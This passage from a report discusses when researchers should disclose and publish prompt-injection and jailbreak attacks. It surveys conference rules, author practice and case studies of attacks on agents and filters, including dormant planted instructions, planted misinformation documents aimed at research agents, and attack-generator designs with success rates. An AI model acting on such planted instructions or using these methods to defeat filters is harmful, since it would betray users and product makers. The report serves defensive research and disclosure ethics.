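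- **Beneficence.** Researchers should weigh the likely benefits against the harms and reduce the harms. The makers might warn their customers before they publish the texts that got past the filter.
- **Justice.** The benefits and burdens should fall fairly. If only large companies can act on a warning in time, publication shifts the risk to small ones.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should obey the law and be open about their methods, so that others can hold them to account.

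The department has since archived the report, but IEEE S&P and NDSS, two leading security conferences, still recommend it to authors for 2027. USENIX, which runs another, asked authors in 2026 for a "stakeholder-based" analysis, in which they consider each group the work might affect. For MailShield, these groups would include the office worker, her employer, Meta and the makers of similar filters.

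The principles can conflict. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma in which an employee reviewing an anonymous paper finds that it reveals a severe flaw in their company's product. Telling the company would protect its customers but break the confidentiality promised to the authors. Authors can prevent this dilemma by informing the company before they submit.

### What four security conferences require

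The fourth large security conference, ACM CCS, published its 2026 rules in its *Call for Papers*. The other three have published their 2027 rules, though USENIX calls its version preliminary. The table lists authors' main duties.

| Conference | Ethics statement | Telling makers about flaws | Code, data and other artefacts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Recommended appendix | No set deadline | Mandatory appendix at submission; files due within three days; public release on acceptance unless the authors justify an exception | Reviewers assess ethics; an artefact committee confirms that the files are public |
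| IEEE S&P 2027 | Mandatory field on the submission form | Strongly recommended before submission; required by the rebuttal deadline | Strongly encouraged | A research ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional section | A report or a plan, if the flaw could have a high impact | Strongly encouraged after acceptance | An ethics review board examines flagged papers |
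| ACM CCS 2026 | Mandatory appendix if the work raises concerns | An example of how to reduce harm, with no set deadline | Mandatory appendix at submission; files due within three days, or a justification | Reviewers |

All four can reject a paper over these matters. At IEEE S&P, failing to tell the maker about a vulnerability can itself count against a paper, because the conference has no conditional acceptance and reviewers judge what the authors have done by the time of the rebuttal. The chairs allow a longer wait only in exceptional cases. IEEE S&P also requires authors who present a new attack tool to discuss in detail whether and how someone could use it for harm.

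USENIX, by contrast, has relaxed its approach to ethics statements, which it required in 2026. It now expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and wants to reserve that effort for new or serious risks. An adaptive attack on an injection filter could fit either category, because the method is established but the texts it produces may be new.

The conferences' rules on artefacts conflict with the duty to limit harm, because attack programs are dual-use. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold an artefact from the public, but asks authors to show it to the reviewers if at all possible. Everything else must still be public. In its 2026 call for artefacts, USENIX listed exploits for unpatched flaws as a possible exception and said it would reject papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason.

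ACM CCS accepts similar reasons, including the danger of releasing attack methods too early, and encourages authors to share a partial, synthetic or redacted version instead. The MailShield paper could release the filter, the benchmark cases and the outcome of every trial, but withhold the attack texts that got through. Reviewers may still reject the paper if they cannot assess its main claim without the missing files.

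Authors can withhold artefacts more easily at the other two conferences, where releasing them is voluntary. IEEE S&P offers badges for artefacts that its committee has checked. The committee will check an exploit that the authors plan to release after an embargo, but not one that they will never release. NDSS's *Artifact Evaluation* is also optional.

USENIX doesn't define adversarial risk, so authors and reviewers have to decide case by case how dangerous an artefact must be before it can be withheld. Any program that finds successful injections carries some risk. If that were enough, the exception would cover nearly every adaptive test, even though these experiments most need checking.

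Artefacts shown only to reviewers can still leak. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that intruders had broken into HotCRP, its submission system, and downloaded about 500 PDF files and attachments. The other three conferences also use HotCRP. If a researcher submits a paper before reporting the flaw to the maker, a breach could expose the flaw before the maker knows about it.

An embargo on the paper itself can allow more time for repairs. Authors in the first USENIX cycle must submit their final papers by 14 January 2027, but they can ask the conference to delay publication until it opens on 11 August. That adds almost seven months, considerably more than Project Zero's 120 days, and should be plenty of time to fix a flaw that can be repaired.

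Two other rules affect repeatable tests. USENIX requires authors to release what others need to repeat an experiment, but in 2027 it will no longer accept replication papers. ACM CCS asks for attacks on machine learning to come with a threat model and evidence that they work across models. This makes the research more informative but also gives authors more model developers to warn.

### What authors do in practice

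The written rules are a poor guide to what researchers do. Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. Most of the calls either didn't mention disclosure or didn't specify which kinds of flaws it covered. Yet reporting flaws to makers was common among the security papers they examined, so reviewers and custom probably do more to enforce it than the calls do.

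Three surveys counted what authors report in their papers:

| Survey | Papers | Discussed ethics | Reported flaws to makers | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 on attacks and defences for language technology, 2019–2024 | 39 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 64% |
| Happe and Cito | 16 on using language models to attack computer systems, describing 15 prototypes | 13 of 15 prototypes | Not counted | 10 of 16 |
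| Koch and colleagues | 23 that looked for security flaws, 2018–2025 | Not counted | 16 of 23 in full, 1 in part | Not counted |

Koch and colleagues also sampled 19 privacy papers, mostly about breaches of data protection law, and found full disclosure in four. Both samples are small. If the 23 security papers were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for 16 of 23 would be about 49% to 84%.

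Lent and colleagues conclude that language researchers lack a culture of disclosure, but the contrast between 0 of 80 and 16 of 23 also comes partly from what the papers attacked. Many of the 80 used older downloadable models such as BERT, or models the researchers had trained themselves, so there was often no product to repair. Even the papers that tested newer commercial models didn't state whether the researchers had told the makers, which is harder to excuse.

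Neither survey measures prompt injection research directly. Lent and colleagues searched a large archive of language research for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", but not "prompt injection". Koch and colleagues left out papers that propose defences, reasoning that such papers have nothing to disclose. But a defence paper with a proper adaptive test does have something to disclose, at least if the test breaks someone else's model or filter.

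Happe and Cito studied a neighbouring field, in which attackers use language models as tools, and found open disagreement about release. The most common justification, given for 60% of the prototypes, was that defenders need to prepare. Fang and colleagues withheld their code because they judged that releasing it would do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues released theirs, arguing that secrecy makes results impossible to reproduce. Some justifications were hard to reconcile with the results. Singer and colleagues reported that their system fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks, but argued in their ethics section that its limited abilities kept the potential harm small.

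Happe and Cito recommend telling makers about specific flaws but releasing general attack tools, as the security industry has long done. By that rule, researchers could publish a program that searches for injections while withholding the texts that worked against a live product until its maker responds. Happe and Cito have a stake in the question, since they wrote three of the 16 papers and released full code with all three.

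Among the 80 language papers, the researchers who claimed their work carried no risk were mostly those proposing defences. Some called misuse unlikely, and others called it impossible. Yang and colleagues (2021) were an exception, warning that attackers could study their defence to find a way around it.

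## What defence papers release and what they hold back

The makers of MailShield, the hypothetical email filter, have 12 attack texts that got past it, along with the program that found them. They could publish anything from a sentence about the kind of attack to a text that works on a customer's live agent. The table lists the options from least to most revealing.

| What the paper publishes | What a reader can check | What an attacker gains |
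|---|---|---|
| The class of attack | Whether the test covered the attacks she worries about | An idea to try |
| Success rates and the attacker's budget | Whether the claim matches the numbers | A sense of which defences are weak |
| Attack code tied to a benchmark | Whether a new search gives a similar rate | A search program to adapt to other targets |
| Attack strings for an open-weight model | Whether each reported success happens again on the same weights | Texts that may work on every unchanged copy |
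| A working attack on a named product | Whether the product is still vulnerable | A ready-made attack on its users until the maker changes something |

### Classes of attack and success rates

Knowing only the class of an attack often helps an attacker very little. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in the Arena contest into 27 strategies and published the list with success rates. The most successful strategy worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

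Attack wording that has already worked is much more useful. The researchers reran attacks that had each worked on at least one model, and the success rates on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were both about five times as high as in the contest. However, some of these attacks had originally worked on those same two models. To prevent misuse, the researchers only outline their five most reusable templates, but they print short examples of three common strategies.

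Describing a new class of attack can help attackers even without examples, but it can also show developers of detectors what they have missed. One such class, studied in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), is planted instructions that stay dormant until a later event in the conversation. Agents carried out the attacker's goal in 16.5% of cases on average, compared with 2.4% when the same goals were written as immediate instructions. Three existing detectors, set to flag 1% of harmless documents, caught at most 52.7% of the delayed instructions.

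### Attack code tied to a benchmark

RETA, a defence from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, trains a model to reason before each action about whether that action serves the user's request. He, Wang and colleagues released the defence and the code for their adaptive attacks with *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). They ran six attack programs on 40 AgentDojo cases each and report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.92% on the retrained Qwen3-4B, or 7 successes in 240 searches.

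A reader cannot tell from a low attack success rate alone whether the defence was strong or the attacks were weak. If the paper also releases its code, another laboratory can raise the attack budget, fix a badly chosen setting or add its own attacks.

Withholding the code would not have stopped a skilled attacker, because a published description was enough for another group to build a similar attack. The genetic search that He and colleagues built with a public tool and settings from the study by Nasr and colleagues was the most successful of the six programs against RETA.

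Tying the attack code to a benchmark gives live products some protection, because the code relies on a simulated mailbox, an automatic score and unlimited retries. The provider of a live product can notice repeated attempts and block them. But adapting the code may not take much work. AutoPI, for example, needs only two functions from a benchmark, and someone could write similar functions for a real agent.

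The RETA paper also prints four rewordings that got past different types of defence, with the attacker's goal left blank. They help readers understand why those defences fail, but an attacker could also use them as templates.

### Attack strings and planted documents

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against jailbreaks, not prompt injection. The researchers tested it with 2,000 strings that they made on 20 source models with the public method GCG, and they link to their code, configuration files and logs. They checked every apparent jailbreak of a defended model by hand and rejected those where the response sounded cooperative but contained nothing usable. Readers need records of the model's responses to judge whether these decisions were too lenient.

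A capable attacker would gain little from such strings, since he can make his own with GCG and a downloaded model. But a string can also work on models and requests it was not made for. Attacks made on other models succeeded 36% of the time on an undefended Mistral model. On the same model, strings optimised for one harmful request worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time. These results are for jailbreaks, and injections may transfer differently.

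In *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a chain of three agents on 301 prompts from ten families of attack, sent directly to the first agent as a user's request would be. They released the code under an open licence and share the full set of prompts only with academic researchers, on request. But they print sample prompts and describe how they generated the set in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

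The restriction therefore withholds very little from an attacker, but it makes the reported results harder to check. An engineer outside academia who doubts the reported absence of high-risk breaches cannot rerun the same 301 prompts. If she builds a similar set and gets a different result, she will not know whether the prompts or the defence caused the difference.

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger reason for withholding material. They attacked research agents, which search the web in several rounds and write a report. Their planted documents corrupt the agent's evidence with false arguments instead of giving it instructions. With five planted documents per question, 26.4% of the reports' content matched the planted claims, with more weight given to claims that shape how a reader sees the topic.

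One defence paper withholds the 125 planted documents and the scripts for making them. It releases the scoring code, overall results, outline templates and a defence that reminds the agent of the original question whenever it plans more research. In a test on ten questions, the defence lowered the score from 38.5% to 18.3%.

Outsiders can check the scoring method and try the defence, but they cannot confirm the 26.4% figure on the original documents. Even with those documents, they could not tell whether the defence is secure. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could get around it by matching documents more closely to the original question, and testing that requires new documents.

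The paper also describes how the documents were written. A person chose the false story and the steps of the argument, a language model wrote drafts, and a person reviewed them. A determined attacker could repeat this process, so the restriction mainly stops people who would only copy finished documents.

### Working attacks on named products

Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested delayed instructions on nine products, including OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google Assistant. In 30 trials per product, the delayed instructions succeeded 43% to 83% of the time, while immediate ones succeeded at most 3%. The researchers used their own test accounts and stole only data they had planted.

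The researchers had started notifying the makers of the affected products when they posted the paper, but had not finished. They are therefore withholding the dataset, the program that generates the attacks and all product-specific details until every affected maker has been told and has had a standard period to make repairs. Among these papers, this one has the strongest case for withholding, because its attacks threaten real users and the makers can do something about them.

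But the paper names the products and reports that the attacks work on them. It also includes two general examples and describes the generator's design, which combines 32 sentence patterns, 10 linking words, 24 triggers and 104 goals. A skilled reader could write new attacks from that description. Any maker not yet notified when the paper appeared would have learned of the problem at the same time as potential attackers. Notifying every maker before publication would have avoided this.

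Szczepaniak and colleagues also offer the generator to vetted researchers on request in their ethics statement. This is compatible with delaying public release, but they do not say whether these requests must also wait until the makers have had time to make repairs.

Outsiders cannot yet check the nine product results. The lowest success rate was 43% (13 of 30 trials), with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 61%. The researchers describe the product trials as evidence of feasibility, not precise measurements. Results on downloadable models, such as the 26.1% success rate on Llama-3.1-70B, should be easier to check once the dataset is public.

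### The Arena's staged release

The organisers of the Arena gave different groups different parts of their data:

| Recipient | Material |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The scenarios and judging system without the contest's attack strings, plus 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks |
| Participating developers | Attacks on their own models and on the open-weight models |
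| UK AISI and CAISI | All the contest data |

A laboratory can use the public kit to write its own attacks and score them under the contest's rules. It can also rerun the 95 attacks on Qwen and see whether it agrees with the judging. But it cannot recalculate the published success rates, because only the organisers and the two institutes hold the full record of attempts.

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, gives another reason for secrecy, which is to keep the benchmark useful for future tests. Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protection for agents, also has a commercial interest in keeping the data private.

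### Whether attacks that fail on closed models are safe to publish

All 95 public attacks worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model in the rerun. Dziemian describes them as "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems". This claim covers only closed models, and the evidence for it is limited.

The researchers ran each attack once on each of ten closed models. An attack with an independent 10% chance of success on each model would still fail all ten runs 35% of the time (0.9^10). The researchers chose these 95 attacks because they had failed, so the 950 failures do not give a useful upper bound on the success rate. Running all the attacks again on the same models would give a fair measurement. If all 950 new runs failed, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate would be about 0.3%, assuming independent runs.

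The test does not protect people who run Qwen. The attacks have already worked on that model at least once, and Gray Swan does not name its maker, Alibaba, among its partner developers. Anyone, including Alibaba, can download the 95 public attacks.

The test also excludes other open-weight models, so an attack could work on DeepSeek or Kimi K2 and still qualify for publication. In the rerun, Qwen attacks often worked on the more vulnerable models, though the 95 public attacks may have lower success rates.

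The test also cannot cover models that did not exist yet. Newer models may resist the attacks better. For example, 16% of the benchmark attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But someone may also build a less resistant model on Qwen's weights. In their jailbreak tests, Wertheizer and colleagues found that attacks transferred more often between models of the same family when the models represented harmful requests in similar ways. If prompt injections transfer the same way, models closely related to Qwen are at greater risk than an unrelated closed model.

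The immediate harm is probably small, because each attack was written for an invented scenario. A real attacker would have to learn which tools the agent has and details such as the identifier of a particular email, then rewrite the attack to fit. Still, a better rule would also consider the people who run the vulnerable model. The organisers could have warned Alibaba, tested the attacks on other open-weight models and published only those that a freely available filter blocks.

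### The argument for publishing attack details

The usual argument for publication is that attackers already have the material, defenders need it, and nobody can check a defence without it.

Attackers already have most of the methods. GCG is public, and many successful Arena strategies were familiar forms of social engineering. Attackers are less likely to have the wording that works. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of them each came from a single person. The grouping method favours this result, because one person's variations tend to resemble each other. Even so, the most reusable wording was not common knowledge among the contest's 464 participants, and publishing it would mostly help less skilled attackers.

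There is good evidence that defenders need examples of attacks. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained existing detectors on delayed instructions, which cut the attack success rate from 34.3% without a defence to about 8%. In tests by He and colleagues, a genetic search still succeeded in half of its 40 cases against a defence trained only on fixed attacks. Training on attacks from a program that learned to find new ones lowered that rate to 17.5%, and the full RETA method lowered it to 7.5%.

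But both groups generated their own training examples, so they did not need anyone else's successful attack strings. *AnchorRep* used no attack examples at all, only 30 harmful requests and some harmless text. A defender who has a description of the attack, or its code, can often generate the examples. That takes computing power, though, and the RETA experiments ran on eight high-end GPUs, so ready-made examples are most useful to small companies and to attackers with few resources.

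Released material also helps others check a defence, as when Kale and Vishwanath used released code to find the shortcuts in earlier probes. Attack strings are more useful for checking some claims than others. Another laboratory can replay the 12 texts that got past MailShield to confirm that the filter fails in those cases. But the makers' claim of security rests on the other 68 cases, where the search found no successful attack. To test that claim, the laboratory needs the search program and its budget, and preferably a stronger attack.

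For most defence papers, releasing the attack code helps others verify the results more than releasing the strings it found. Once the code and the defended model are both public, the strings add little risk. Against RETA on Qwen3-4B, successful searches took a median of 19 steps, so anyone with the code could soon find new attacks. This is only a rough guide, because a step means something different in each attack program. For a product that people can reach only through its provider, a published string adds more risk because it spares the attacker a search that the provider might have noticed, and it helps outsiders check only that one attack.

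Supporters of publication often compare attack programs with hacking tools, which security companies have long published so that people can test their own systems. Happe and Cito's recommendation to release general tools follows the same reasoning. The comparison works well when the defender can act on what the tool finds. The office worker's employer, for example, could run RETA's attack code against its own agent and limit which messages the agent may send. The comparison works less well if the employer uses a closed product and can only wait for the maker to fix it.

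### Evidence from real attacks

The risk of publication depends on whether criminals reuse published injections. Szczepaniak and colleagues say that their class of attack has already been "demonstrated in the wild". The examples they cite come from security researchers, including Rehberger's work on delayed actions in Google's Gemini. These examples show that such attacks work on real products, but not that criminals have copied them.

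Other researchers do build on published attacks. Rehberger's attack waited for one particular kind of event. Szczepaniak and colleagues extended the idea to many triggers and goals, and also built a detector for it. A criminal could have extended the attack in the same way without building the detector.

The lack of a documented criminal case would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful injection may leave no trace in the agent's reply, as the Arena showed. A victim may never learn that an agent was hijacked, and an investigator who finds the planted text may be unable to tell whether the attacker copied it or wrote it.

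Rapid7 found that attackers often exploit ordinary software flaws soon after disclosure. These attacks exploit a specific error in identical copies of a program. An injection usually has to fit a particular agent and task, so attackers may gain less from copying one and reuse it less often, but nobody has measured how much less.

### What the ethics statements judge

A useful ethics statement says who could be harmed, how much the release would help an attacker and what would change the decision. The five statements and explanations here vary widely:

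| Source | Specific judgement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Public release must wait for repairs, and the benefit of a benchmark outweighs the small added risk of general templates | Evidence that the added risk is small |
| Pan and colleagues | The attack could aid misinformation campaigns, and the withheld parts would lower their cost the most | Whether the makers of the three tested agents were told |
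| Dziemian and colleagues | The public attacks worked on no closed model tested | The risk to people who run Qwen |
| He and colleagues | Attack code is dual-use, but repeatable tests expose failures that fixed tests miss | How much the code would help an attacker |
| Gosmar and Dahl | None; they appeal to "responsible disclosure practices" | Any account of who might be harmed |

He and colleagues say they ran their experiments only on simulated tasks and organised the released code for benchmark use. The simulation protected people during the research, but it does not limit what others do with the code. They also say the study involves no vulnerabilities that warrant disclosure to a maker. Yet their attacks got past PromptGuard and PIGuard, filters that other people may be using. Another warning might have achieved little, since Nasr and colleagues had already published attacks on both filters,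 but He and colleagues do not give this reason.

Gosmar and Dahl use "responsible disclosure" to mean sharing the prompts only with academics, which is a different precaution from warning a maker before publication.

The makers of MailShield could give more specific reasons for what they release and when. They might say that the 12 texts work on version 2 of the filter, which 200 companies use, and that an update will reach those companies by 1 March. They could add that anyone with the public search program could find similar texts within 200 attempts. On those grounds, they would release the search code now and the texts on 1 April. Readers could disagree with each part of this reasoning, which they cannot do with a statement that the work is meant to help defenders.

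### Checking attacks that stay private

**Vetted access** allows the most thorough check because another laboratory can rerun the original attacks and read every transcript, but someone has to decide whom to trust. Gosmar and Dahl limit access to academics, which excludes most company engineers and does not guarantee that recipients will keep the prompts safe. Szczepaniak and colleagues promise to vet researchers but do not give their criteria. Each additional copy can leak, and the arrangement fails if the authors stop answering requests. A critic who finds a mistake may also be unable to publish the attack text that proves it.

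Outside evaluators can examine withheld material and publish their conclusions without releasing it. UK AISI and CAISI can run the entire Arena benchmark, and conference reviewers sometimes see artefacts that the public cannot. This limits how many people hold the attacks, but everyone else has to rely on the evaluator's skill and independence. Both institutes gave feedback on the contest's scenarios and scoring, so a group uninvolved in the design would provide a stronger check. Evaluators also don't have time to examine every defence paper.

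**Hidden test servers** let an organiser test agents without releasing the attacks. A developer submits an agent, or gives the server access to one, and receives a score. Gray Swan's offer to evaluate models on the full Arena benchmark serves the same purpose. Many developers can be scored on the same attacks, but they may have to expose unreleased defences to the organiser, and someone has to pay for the computing and keep the service running.

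If a hidden server returns only a percentage, outsiders also cannot find scoring errors like those in the AgentDojo contest. A developer who submits dozens of versions and keeps the best may gradually fit the defence to the hidden attacks, so the organiser has to limit submissions. A fixed set of attacks is not an adaptive test, even if it is kept secret.

Under any of these arrangements, authors can easily add a safeguard by publishing a cryptographic hash of the withheld file with the paper. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the authors have not added, removed or changed any attacks since. The hash does not show that the attacks ever worked, so someone still has to run them.
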